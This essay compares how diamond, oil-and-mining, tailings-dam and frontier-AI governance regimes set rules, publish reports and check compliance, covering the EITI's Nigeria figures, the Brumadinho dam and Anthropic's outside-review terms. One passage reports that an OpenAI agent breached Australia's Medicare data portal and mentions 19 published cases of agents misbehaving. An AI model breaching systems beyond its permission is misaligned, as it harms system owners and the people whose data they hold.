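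Governments that wanted to act did so outside the Kimberley Process. The United States and Britain had sanctioned Alrosa by June 2022, and African producers later accused Western countries of bypassing the scheme with such measures. The accusation is fair, but the scheme's consensus rule left those countries no way to act through it.

### Why the EITI's rules grew wider

The oil and mining initiative's rules at first covered only payments and receipts, and have since been expanded several times. *Critical Reflections on 15 Years of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, the introduction to a collection of studies, describes the initiative as a compromise that the British government negotiated between campaigners, who wanted compulsory reporting of payments, and companies, which resisted it.

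The EITI turned its requirements into a set of Rules in 2009, revised them in 2011 and replaced them with the EITI Standard in 2013. The 2013 edition required payment figures for each project, to match new American and European laws. Reports also had to cover production levels, companies' social spending and the money that central governments pass to mining regions, as well as tax and royalties. The 2016 edition also required members to disclose by 2020 who ultimately owns the companies, known as beneficial ownership. More editions followed in 2019 and 2023.

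Compliance with the 2013 Standard lagged well behind its requirements. The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research and advocacy group, reviewed the first 22 reports under the Standard and found that they were fuller than earlier reports but generally used data that was two years old. Most did not break figures down by project, although the Standard required it.

The Kimberley Process and the EITI both decide by consensus, but they differ in who has to agree, which is the main reason the EITI changed and the Kimberley Process did not. Each of the Kimberley Process's 60 members holds a veto. In the EITI only the 20 people on the Board have to agree, so most member governments are not on it and must accept a new edition of the Standard or leave. Campaigners have seats on the Board, and the Publish What You Pay coalition pressed for the changes in 2013 and 2016. The Standard's requirements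 are also easier to accept, because a government can publish production figures without admitting that its soldiers have killed anyone.

Having campaigners on the Board did not stop companies from resisting disclosure elsewhere. In 2017 ExxonMobil and Chevron both had seats on the Board. That February the American Petroleum Institute, their industry's lobby, persuaded the US government to overturn a rule that would have made oil and mining companies listed on American exchanges publish their payments to governments around the world. In November the United States stopped trying to meet the Standard at home, and campaigners blamed the companies' opposition. The country remained a "supporting country", which formally required only a public endorsement. *Developing countries call for EITI reform after US exit* (Edwards, 2017) quoted Cielo Magno, a Board member for civil society, who called it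 anomalous that members could endorse the principles globally and oppose them in their own countries.

This was a milder form of capture than the diamond veto. Rich supporting countries and multinational companies helped write rules that mainly bound poorer governments. They could not stop the rules from expanding, but they could keep them from applying in their own territory.

In each member country, a multi-stakeholder group of officials, companies and campaigners oversees the work and can adapt it to local conditions. Campaigners have faced the most direct pressure in these groups. In Mongolia, officials at first chose the campaigners' representatives, but later reversed this. Azerbaijan committed to the initiative in 2003, but its group did not meet until 2010. Öge's study of Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, in the *Critical Reflections* collection, found that governments had undermined independent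 organisations by co-opting, harassing and repressing them, and that civil rights did not improve after the countries joined. A 2011 survey of campaigners in member countries found that intimidation remained a significant problem in some of those countries.

The EITI adopted a protocol to protect civil society in 2015. The protocol can give campaigners grounds for complaint, but it can't make criticising an authoritarian government safe. Magno and Gatmaytan, in the same collection, found that countries with more political freedom were more likely to meet the EITI's requirements. The shared seats seem to work best where campaigners already had some freedom to speak.

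Remadji and Janszky found that the process in Chad was so complex and centralised that only transparency specialists and the educated elite could take part, and that companies and the state gained most from it. A villager near an oil field who cannot follow the accounts gains little from a seat on a committee.

### Two standards for mines

Mining companies face similar arguments about who should write the standards for certifying a mine as responsible. Four organisations have been merging their programmes into one, the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative. They are the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), whose members include Rio Tinto, BHP, Glencore and Vale; the Mining Association of Canada; the World Gold Council; and the Copper Mark, which certifies copper producers.

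The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance, by contrast, gives two board seats each to mining companies, firms that buy minerals, investors, trade unions, other non-governmental organisations and communities affected by mines. If both representatives of one group vote against a proposal, it goes back for more discussion. The board therefore can't adopt a standard over the objections of the mining companies, the unions or the communities.

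A commentary published by Project Syndicate sets out the critics' case against the industry's standard. The draft standard had three levels, "foundational", "good" and "leading", and companies could fall below even the lowest during the assurance process. The critics said the foundational level did not match international norms, including the World Bank Group's standards for the projects it finances. Their main objection was that the draft did not protect indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent, the right to accept or refuse a project on their land before it starts. More than half of the minerals needed for clean energy and similar technologies lie on or near indigenous land.

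The critics also cited an assessment by the campaign coalition Lead the Charge, in which the ICMM's existing programme met only 16% of the criteria. They added that ICMM members made up more than half of the 20 firms behind most of the alleged human rights abuses in critical-minerals mining. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ICMM members are among the world's largest miners and would appear often on any such list.

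The commentary is an opinion piece and gives little space to the industry's side. The four sponsors mainly argue that competing standards confuse buyers and burden mines with repeated audits, and that a single standard would reach many more sites. They also argue that levels would give a badly run mine a place to start. They released a draft for public consultation, and their advisory group has included buyers such as BMW and Tesla. They have also proposed a governing board that includes outsiders.

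The industry's best argument for its own programmes is that far more mines take part in them than have completed audits under the jointly run standard. Potoski and Prakash's theory of clubs would predict lower participation in the stricter programme. A mine that would fail the stricter audit may still improve a little under a looser one.

The label becomes a problem when others rely on it. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act uses certification as a sign that a company sources minerals responsibly, and 78% of the carmakers that Lead the Charge assessed said that such schemes informed their choice of suppliers. Mines could then win contracts by meeting a low foundational level that the industry wrote for itself, and communities that had no vote on that level would bear the consequences.

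### AI companies as authors of their own thresholds

No AI company needs anyone's consent to write its frontier safety framework. One threshold in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company decided what counted as significant. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer judged whether a model had reached the threshold. The board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company.

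A company that writes its own safety thresholds also chooses which dangers they cover. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked the risk that models could become dangerously persuasive, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other company policies. OpenAI had reasons for the change, but it did not need any outsider to accept them. A similar change in the Kimberley Process would have needed the agreement of every participating government.

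Outsiders can advise AI companies on their safety rules. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing risks and judging their safety frameworks, but a company could meet this requirement by saying that no outsiders were involved. Anthropic's 2024 policy provided for consulting external experts and for telling the US government when a model needed stronger safeguards, but neither the experts nor the government could overrule the company.

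AI companies negotiated the 2023 White House commitments with an outside party, the government, and the scope changed within two months. In July the commitments covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan were named as examples of that frontier. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model.

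Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some scale of overall ability, and a smaller company's best model scores 60. If that company builds a model that scores 80, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. For a company that already leads the market, both wordings cover the same models. The change therefore broadened the promises mainly for companies behind the leaders, including newcomers such as Adobe and Salesforce, which would otherwise have promised almost nothing. Here a government extended the scope, but it could do so only with willing signatories.

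Both versions still left out a good deal. The September wording didn't cover a cheaper model that was less powerful than the company's best, however many people used it. Neither version defined how to measure "overall more powerful", so a company could judge this for itself. It is also unclear whether "current" meant 2023 or the day of each new release. A baseline fixed in 2023 would cover almost every major model since then, while a moving one would cover only models more powerful than any before them.

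The promises were also vague about what companies had to do. Wang and colleagues found that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to score companies. Some promises didn't suit the companies that made them. For example, companies that mostly do not build models promised to protect model weights.

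Companies can reasonably claim a large part in writing such rules. They see a model's abilities months before anyone else, employ many of the people who know how to test for them, and can run experiments that need the unreleased model. A threshold written without that knowledge might be impossible to measure, or might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. In New Delhi, VanderLinden made a similar point about diamonds, saying that governments needed a definition they could apply and the trade could put into practice. The World Diamond Council's 2018 proposal shows that an industry will sometimes ask for broader rules than governments will accept.

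That claim is stronger for some decisions than for others. The developer may be best placed to judge whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, which is a technical question. But how much added epidemic risk the public should bear is not a technical question. The developer has no special knowledge of it and has the most to lose from a strict answer. When diamond dealers proposed a rule about soldiers, most of the burden would have fallen on someone else, whereas an AI company that lowers its own threshold may have to delay its own product.

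Moving the decision to a common body would help only if the body had a good voting rule. If every AI company had to agree to a shared threshold, the least cautious company could keep it weak and later block any tightening as models improved. If governments had to agree unanimously, one country protecting its own leading company could do the same. The mining assurance board is a better model for AI because it gives a block of votes to the people who bear the risk and another to the companies. But companies can decline to take part, as most mining companies have.

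## What public reporting achieves

Outsiders can hold a government or a company to a rule only if they know what it has done. The EITI exists largely to give them that information, and researchers have had two decades to study its effects. AI companies publish a good deal too, but nearly always without a second party whose records could be checked against theirs.

### Two sets of books

In each member country, the multi-stakeholder group decides which payments the EITI report will cover and the size below which payments can be left out. Companies then state what they paid, and government bodies state what they received. An independent administrator compares the two sets of figures and asks both sides about any difference. The country publishes the corrected figures and any remaining gap.

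The process runs smoothly in Britain. UK EITI (2025) reported that 47 companies took part for 2024, 34 in oil and gas and 13 in mining and quarrying. The cut-off was £86,000 for each kind of payment. The companies' and government's figures for the total, £5.23 billion, matched to within £31. The government published its own figures for companies that declined to take part, which came to 1.4% of the total.

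The sums that companies and the tax office report can differ even when both are honest. UK EITI explains that British oil companies sometimes pay three taxes in one instalment and don't divide it among them until it is too late for the report. The report doesn't cover one of the three taxes, so a company that hasn't divided its payment may report a larger sum than the tax office does.

Matching finds almost no discrepancies in a country with good records, and the British group has not matched licence fees since 2022 because earlier rounds found no material differences. The figures for each company are more informative. BP paid the British state £809 million for 2024, while Shell got back £22 million more than it paid, mainly because of refunds of petroleum revenue tax. Voters who think North Sea taxes are too low or too high can at least use these figures to argue their case.

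### Nigeria's figures for 2023

Nigeria, a big oil producer whose citizens have long suspected that money goes missing, is closer to the kind of country the EITI's founders had in mind. Its national EITI body, NEITI (2024), published its report on 2023 in September 2024, using forms from 62 companies. The table shows some of the report's main figures in millions of US dollars.

| Payment | Companies' first figure | Government's first figure | Companies' final figure | Government's final figure |
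|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil royalty | 3,364 | 2,545 | 3,624 | 3,624 |
| Gas royalty | 451 | 296 | 2,055 | 2,055 |
| Petroleum profit tax | 3,107 | 2,700 | 2,778 | 2,778 |
| Value added tax | 2,147 | 855 | 842 | 843 |
| Hydrocarbon tax | 645 | 54 | 57 | 57 |
| Export supervision fee | 6,257 | 4,728 | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| All matched payments | 22,966 | 16,693 | 22,652 | 22,654 |

The companies initially reported $6.27 billion more than the government did. The administrator checked the forms against source documents, and corrections cut the gap to $2.7 million. The government's total rose by almost $6 billion, while the companies' total fell by $314 million. The corrections suggest that the initial gap came from bad record-keeping, though they don't rule out theft. Anyone who saw only the uncorrected figures might have concluded that officials had stolen $6 billion.

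The government's figure for hydrocarbon tax was nearly right, but the companies had overstated their payments by more than ten times. On gas royalties, both sides had left out more than three quarters of the final amount. Comparing their statements would have revealed only a $155 million gap in royalties. Checking the statements against documents revealed about $1.6 billion more that neither side had stated.

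A match between company and government figures also doesn't always show that they are right. NEITI lists the export supervision fee among the payments that only one side disclosed, yet prints identical final figures for companies and government. The fee makes up 28% of the matched total, and it rose by 450% from 2022 while total revenue from the industry fell by 14%. The figures could be right, but since only one side disclosed the fee, the match isn't evidence that they are.

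A matched payment can also be less than the company owed. The report's list of debts is more useful for checking this. In mid-2024 the industry still owed the state $6.07 billion and 66.4 billion naira, mostly in unpaid oil royalties. The equivalent debt in the report on 2021 was $8.26 billion. Fenton Villar's *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* cites an estimate that EITI reporting has uncovered nearly $10 billion of missing tax and royalty payments in Nigeria.

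Identifying a debt in a public report does not ensure that it is collected. In August 2026, a committee of Nigeria's Senate gave four oil companies 48 hours to appear and answer questions raised in the reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to *Extractives* (2026), a column in the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY. The columnist, Oke Epia, noted that such ultimatums usually expire without follow-up, and argued that disclosure can even serve as a decoy, because a government can point to its reports while nobody has to answer for what is in them.

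The EITI has recently asked for information that no second party records. Dickson (2026), in *Nigeria's first methane disclosure raises questions over repeated figures, missing data*, examined Nigeria's first public greenhouse gas figures for individual companies and found repeated numbers, incomplete methane data and inconsistent lists of which companies had reported. The recipient of a royalty can record it independently, but a methane leak has no recipient, so readers have to take the company's word unless someone measures the leak.

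### What the evaluations found

Rustad and colleagues sorted eleven EITI goals into three kinds. Institutional goals are about the EITI's standing, such as making its name known and making transparency a norm. Operational goals cover what it produces, including a clear standard, national reports and working stakeholder groups. Developmental goals concern the public and include less corruption, more revenue and investment, and better living standards.

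By early 2017 the same three researchers had gathered 50 studies and coded each one, goal by goal, as finding success, mixed results or failure, or as too early to tell. They reported in *Has the EITI been successful?*, a brief for the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, that the EITI had done best on its institutional goals. It had done fairly well at setting standards, publishing reports and giving campaigners seats alongside officials, although many of those campaigners had little influence. There was little systematic evidence that it had stirred public debate or improved people's lives.

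The results on corruption were mixed. Some studies found improvement in particular countries, especially those with strong civil society, but few found a general fall among members. There was stronger evidence that foreign investment, like aid, rose after a country joined. Surprisingly, no study had tested whether the EITI raised the government's share of oil revenue.

These tallies are rough. The researchers did not grade the studies by quality, so a descriptive essay could count for as much as a careful statistical comparison, and they warned against relying on the totals. Some of the evidence for success was also thin. For example, one piece of evidence was that a Google search for the EITI returned about thirty times as many hits as one for the Kimberley Process. However, the researchers left out the EITI's own yearly progress reports. They read one third of these reports, and all but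 two of the verdicts in them were successes.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had set out how publication is supposed to improve people's lives. Suppose a report reveals an unpaid royalty. A journalist or campaigner has to notice it, enough people have to care, and some official has to fear the consequences of doing nothing. Then the royalty has to be paid, and the money has to go to public services such as clinics rather than to officials' relatives. Rustad and colleagues write that the EITI's secretariat was reluctant to spell out such a sequence because it thought members could agree more easily on small practical steps. Without it, a researcher who finds no fall in poverty can't tell which part of the sequence failed.

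### A study that found lower corruption

The most favourable statistical result comes from Fenton Villar, who thought earlier researchers had used the wrong measure of corruption. The World Bank's popular corruption index changes its scale every year, so a country's scores in 2004 and 2014 are not strictly comparable. Fenton Villar instead used the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 questions from 17 international surveys on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean that people perceive more corruption.

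The study covered 78 developing countries between 2002, the year before the EITI's founding conference, and 2016. Of these, 33 had committed to the EITI, and the EITI had judged 21 of the 33 fully compliant with its rules. Fenton Villar used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels:

effect = (change in members' scores) − (change in non-members' scores)

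The subtraction removes the effect of any worldwide fall in corruption. It also removes any lasting difference between the two groups, such as members having always been more corrupt.

On this simple comparison, the EITI made almost no difference. Non-members' scores fell by 0.070 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely countries' scores spread around the average). Members' scores fell by 0.025 more than non-members' scores, and compliant members' scores fell by 0.128 more than non-members' scores. Neither difference was statistically significant.

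But the two groups already differed in 2002, by about three quarters of a standard deviation or more in income, dependence on aid and corruption itself. Fenton Villar therefore added a second step, entropy balancing, which gives more weight to poor, aid-dependent non-members and less to richer ones. The weights are set so that the non-members' average matches the members' on income, aid, trade, investment, resource wealth, conflict, democracy, press freedom and initial corruption.

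With the weights applied, members' scores fell by 0.347 standard deviations more than non-members' scores, and the figure for compliant members was 0.391. Both results were statistically significant, the second more strongly. An effect of 0.347 means about 64% of members would score better than the average non-member, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Fenton Villar also ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for 1997 to 2002, before any country could have joined, when a sound comparison should show no effect. The unweighted comparison showed a small but significant difference, with members doing slightly worse, and the weighted one showed none. This favors the weighted result. Even so, nearly all of the estimated benefit appears only after the adjustment, as in Potoski and Prakash's study of certified factories.

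The indicator measures perceived corruption across a whole government. Fenton Villar argues that such a broad score dilutes any effect on the oil and mining sector, which would make the estimate too low. But perceptions can improve without any change in conduct. Zambian officials said they wanted to join partly to correct public misconceptions about corruption, and if they succeeded, the score would have fallen even if corruption had not changed.

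Results for other corruption indices were mostly in the same direction, though not always statistically significant. Countries that had belonged for longer did not improve more. Fenton Villar suggests that years of membership are a poor measure because some governments delay. Governments took on average 17 months to move from announcing a commitment to becoming a candidate, and about four more years to reach compliance.

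### Why membership is hard to separate from its causes

Countries choose whether to join the EITI, and their reasons for joining may themselves affect corruption. For example, a reforming president might win an election in 2007, prosecute several ministers, move tax payments online and join the EITI to show donors that the government is serious. If surveys found less corruption by 2016, the calculation would attribute the whole drop to the EITI, although the prosecutions may have caused most of it.

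Neither of Fenton Villar's methods deals with this case. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between countries, but not a change of direction that coincides with joining. The weights match countries as they were in 2002, five years before the hypothetical election. Fenton Villar calculated that a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of joining by about 2.5 to overturn the main result, and considered the result reasonably safe. But a reforming government could plausibly have that large an effect on whether a country joins, so this is only limited reassurance.

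The result for compliant members has another weakness. To become compliant, a government must publish the reports and keep its stakeholder group working for years, so the EITI's procedure selects governments that cooperate. The fair comparison would be with members that had committed but not complied. Fenton Villar tried this, but only 12 countries fit that description, and weighting could not make them resemble the 21 compliant ones. Fenton Villar therefore warns against crediting compliance with the larger improvement.

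Selection can also hide a real benefit, because governments that join only to please donors, and publish as little as possible, lower the members' average. Counting late joiners lowers it too, because a country that committed in 2013 has had little time to change. Sovacool and colleagues found no significant change in corruption, and Fenton Villar thinks this is partly because they counted every country that joined before 2014 as a member.

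Two firms, Voconiq and Square Circle, began an independent evaluation of the EITI in December 2021, using country and policy case studies, a document review and a worldwide survey of people involved. According to the EITI's summary, the evaluators judged the initiative effective and mostly relevant and sustainable, and found that it generally increased transparency, participation and accountability. They did not find consistent improvements in how countries governed their extractive industries more broadly, and the evidence that the EITI had changed how companies operate was weaker still.

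The survey and case studies show what no index can, for instance that local communities often see little of the EITI because nobody has the money or the procedures to involve them. But people who have spent years on a stakeholder group are likely to think well of it, and their answers can't show what would have happened without one.

There is strong evidence that EITI membership gets governments to publish, but the evidence that publishing reduces corruption is suggestive at best. Reporting is still useful, since nobody could collect Nigeria's unpaid royalties without first knowing about them, but it is most useful where a parliament, a court or a newspaper can act on the reports.

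### Scoring AI companies by what they publish

AI companies' promises have no equivalent of the EITI's administrator, so Wang and colleagues checked them from outside. They used 30 questions about the White House commitments and, for each one, checked whether each of the sixteen signatories had published enough to show that it had done what it promised. One question was whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model.

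The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical papers and safety policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, but two people answering at random would agree on about half of such questions. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

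The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The summary by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but elsewhere the paper gives an average of 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the zeros in one place and given full marks in another. At least ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had published nothing that earned a point.

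Some other results were nearly meaningless. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, the best result, but many made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Every company published something about what its models can do, but it would do that anyway to sell them. None had published enough to show that it was helping citizens understand the technology.

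The scores measure only the published evidence of what companies did. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company may have fully kept another promise without saying so. Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, because a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. But on each of the three security questions, at least one company earned a point, so companies could evidently say a little more.

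Scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing.

The scores also don't establish that signing early made companies more careful. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. These were mostly the biggest developers, with the most staff to write safety papers and the most to gain from looking responsible. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. The EITI has the same selection problem, and without scores from before July 2023 nobody can measure what the promises changed.

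Later assessments also gave companies low scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring whose first edition inspired Wang and colleagues' method, reported that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new questions and newly added companies. An expert panel graded eight companies on safety more broadly, and none scored above a C+. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published those grades in December 2025.

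### Reports on the company's own schedule

Anthropic reports more regularly than most AI companies. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause serious harm and which safeguards are in place, and gives the company's judgement of the remaining risk. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress towards these goals, but it doesn't treat them as binding.

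This reporting answers one of Wang and colleagues' complaints, that companies should regularly explain how they are meeting their promises. A reader can compare one Risk Report with the next and ask why a judgement has changed. The graded roadmap makes it harder for a company to drop a goal silently, because readers will notice a missing grade.

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, does the work and grades the results, much as chemical firms did under Responsible Care. It does publish the grades, but it also decides what its reports say. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report and said the report understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

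Regular reports are also of little use to people who need to know about an incident within days. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

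OpenAI received full marks for sharing information in Wang and colleagues' study, eighteen months before the breach. It earned them partly by agreeing to give a US government institute access to its models and by belonging to industry forums. The marks were evidence that OpenAI had channels for passing on information, but not that it would use them promptly or for a government with which it had no such agreement. The 2023 promise was only to "work toward information sharing" with companies and governments.

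By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Researchers can learn from those cases, and publishing them suggests that avoiding embarrassment was not OpenAI's main concern. But publication came months too late to help the people running the Medicare portal, who could have checked their systems in June if someone had told them.

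The promise to share information is one of the few AI commitments that an administrator could check as the EITI checks royalties, because both the sender and the recipient can keep records. Each company could list the incidents it had reported to governments, with dates, and each government could list the incidents it had heard about. Comparing the lists would quickly reveal a mismatch or a three-month delay. An incident that a company told nobody about would appear on neither list, just as most of Nigeria's gas royalties were missing from both sides' first figures until someone examined the documents. The check would also need a reporting deadline, which the 2023 promise lacked and some American states have since written into law.

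## Who checks compliance

Comparing two sets of records works for royalties and might work for incident reports. Most promises have no second set of records, so somebody has to visit, ask questions and form a judgement. How far others can trust that judgement depends on who chose the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, how much the public gets to read and what happens after a bad finding. The diamond scheme relies on visits by other members, the EITI uses its own assessors, and mining companies hire engineers to judge whether their dams are safe.

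### Visits by fellow members

Kimberley members agreed on a system of peer review in 2003, the scheme's first year, and revised it in 2006 and 2019. Every member submits a yearly report, and a team from other countries and organisations visits it at least once every five years. If there are credible signs that a country is breaking the rules, the chair can send an extra mission.

Benson, in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, describes the teams from the industry's side. Governments, trade bodies and campaign groups put forward experts. A team usually has five people, drawn from all three groups, and no government or organisation may send more than two. The visit lasts about a working week. The team shows its draft to the chair and to the government under review, then files a final report with the working group that monitors the scheme.

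A week-long visit gives a team enough time to inspect a customs office and read its files, but not to follow stones from a riverbed through a chain of middlemen. In a review of its first three years, the Kimberley Process (2006) found that the visits had improved how members ran the scheme. But it acknowledged problems of weak or total non-compliance that the visits would not have uncovered, because the teams had no time for deep research. A government also had to consent to a visit.

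Campaigners were blunter after the scheme's first decade. In a statement reprinted by the Paris diamond firm Rubel & Ménasché, the civil society coalition praised some review teams for excellent reports but complained that others delivered theirs very late, with little or no follow-up. Reviewers' own governments or organisations pay their costs, so some governments take part often and others never do. In countries where people dig for diamonds by hand, the coalition said, officials could not say confidently where up to a quarter or even half of their exports came from. Years of recommendations seemed to have changed little in some of those countries.

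Members agreed to publish the review reports unless the government concerned objected, but according to the coalition they had not put this into practice. Benson defends the secrecy, arguing that governments speak frankly in private and that the aim is to fix problems rather than to shame anyone. In Benson's account, most countries in difficulty went along with the reviewers' remedies because they would otherwise have lost lawful access to the market. That is plausible, given the ban on trading with outsiders, but nobody outside the scheme can confirm it without the reports. If a government resists, formal action against it requires a consensus that includes that government.

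### Scores from the EITI's own assessors

In the EITI's early years, each country hired and paid its own validator from an approved list. The EITI later gave this work to its international secretariat, so governments no longer choose their own validators.

Nigeria's latest Validation began on 1 July 2026, after the country submitted its evidence on transparency, stakeholder engagement, and outcomes and impact. Three assessors visited from 10 to 14 August, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). They met the head of the state oil company, a minister, senators and the anti-corruption agencies. They also consulted campaigners and people from communities in Rivers and Zamfara States, where companies extract oil and minerals. The assessors promised a draft within three weeks and gave Nigeria a month to respond. They planned to present the final report at the EITI's conference in Brussels in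 October.

Assessors mark each requirement in the Standard: 100 if the country exceeds it, 90 if it fully meets it, 60 if it mostly does, 30 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. They average the marks within each of the three areas and then average the areas. allAfrica reported that Nigeria scored 72 in 2023, which the EITI classes as moderate. The overall score can hide a low mark for transparency, the reason the initiative exists, since a country with 90 for stakeholder engagement, 66 for outcomes and 60 for transparency would also score 72.

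Still, campaigners can compare a country's EITI score with its last one or with a neighbour's, and ask the government to explain a fall, which Kimberley reviews rarely let them do. The EITI Board decides the final result and can suspend a country that does badly.

The assessors face pressure. They work for an organisation that wants to keep its members, and they depend on the national body for many of their meetings. In Nigeria they praised that body's consultations at the end of the visit, and its spokesperson passed the praise to newspapers before the assessors had finished a draft. The marks are also limited in scope. Nigeria can earn full marks for disclosing that oil companies owe it billions in royalties, even if it collects none of the money.

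### The dam that engineers declared stable

On 25 January 2019 a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, collapsed and released nearly 10 million cubic metres of tailings, the wet waste from processing ore. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen around lunchtime and killed 270 people. Bereaved families count 272, because two of the women who died were pregnant. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months earlier, engineers from the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable.

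Brazilian rules required mine owners to file such declarations regularly with the regulator. The owner chose and paid the engineers and supplied the data. Brumadinho shows what can happen when the party under inspection hires the inspector, although the rules there were law rather than a voluntary regime.

Engineers judge a slope by its factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength of the dam's material ÷ load pushing it to slide

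A dam with a factor of safety just above 1 should stand, but engineers want a margin because they never know the material exactly. In 2018 TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the case in which waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength and behave like a liquid. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Investigators later obtained an email from May 2018 in which a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam, strictly speaking, did not pass. The engineer expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway, and TÜV SÜD did sign.

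An expert panel commissioned for Vale concluded in December 2019 that the tailings had liquefied and that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress beforehand. The dam's thin calculated safety margin was therefore one of the few warnings anyone could have given the people in the canteen.

State prosecutors charged sixteen people with homicide in January 2020, eleven from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. They alleged that Vale had moved work away from engineering firms that would not vouch for the dam, and that TÜV SÜD had put its business with Vale ahead of an honest assessment of the dam. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022 over what it called fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for $55.9 million the next year, so the claim never went to trial. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. The criminal case moved from state to federal court, which scheduled witness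 hearings from February 2026 into 2027, so there is no verdict yet on the prosecutors' allegations.

Even without a verdict, the incentives clearly favored signing. A firm that refused could expect to lose the client at once, while one that signed would suffer only if the dam failed. Most dams with thin safety margins don't fail in any given year.

In August 2020 the International Council on Mining and Metals, the UN Environment Programme and an investor group, the Principles for Responsible Investment, responded by launching a voluntary standard, the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. The mining council's members promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025.

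Several of its 77 requirements deal with pressure on engineers. Outside reviewers must examine the most dangerous dams at least every five years, and the same contractor can't do two consecutive reviews of a dam. A contractor that can't get the next review has less reason to please the owner. Purchasing staff may advise on the choice of the engineer responsible for a dam, but a senior executive who answers to the chief executive and the board must make the decision. The owner still selects and pays the reviewer, though, and a firm that gives up one dam may hope for work on another. An institute that the three sponsors set up in 2025 is meant to oversee audits against the standard.

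### Outside review at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets the rules for outside review of the company's regular Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain a review if a report covers a model that the company judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the omitted information is that important. The trust can also request a review at any time.

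Anthropic chooses the reviewers but needs the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company, and reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The company also says it won't use teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Before giving reviewers the report, Anthropic may remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of the redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

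These terms are much better than TÜV SÜD's, as a comparison on the same five questions shows.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley review visit | The scheme, from members' volunteers | The reviewers' own governments or organisations | About a week of meetings and site visits | Very little | Recommendations; formal action needs consensus |
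| EITI Validation | The EITI secretariat | The EITI's common budget | Country's evidence, plus interviews | Report and scores | Board may suspend the country |
| Dam declaration in Brazil, 2018 | The mine owner | The mine owner | The owner's data and the site | Little beyond the result | Regulator could close the dam |
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Unspecified | Nearly the whole Risk Report | The reviewer's comments, without confidential details | The company decides |

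The policy is weakest in the last column. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve a Risk Report before the outside reviewers receive it, and a critical review does not oblige them to change anything. The company describes the arrangement as an experiment and hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board considers a report.

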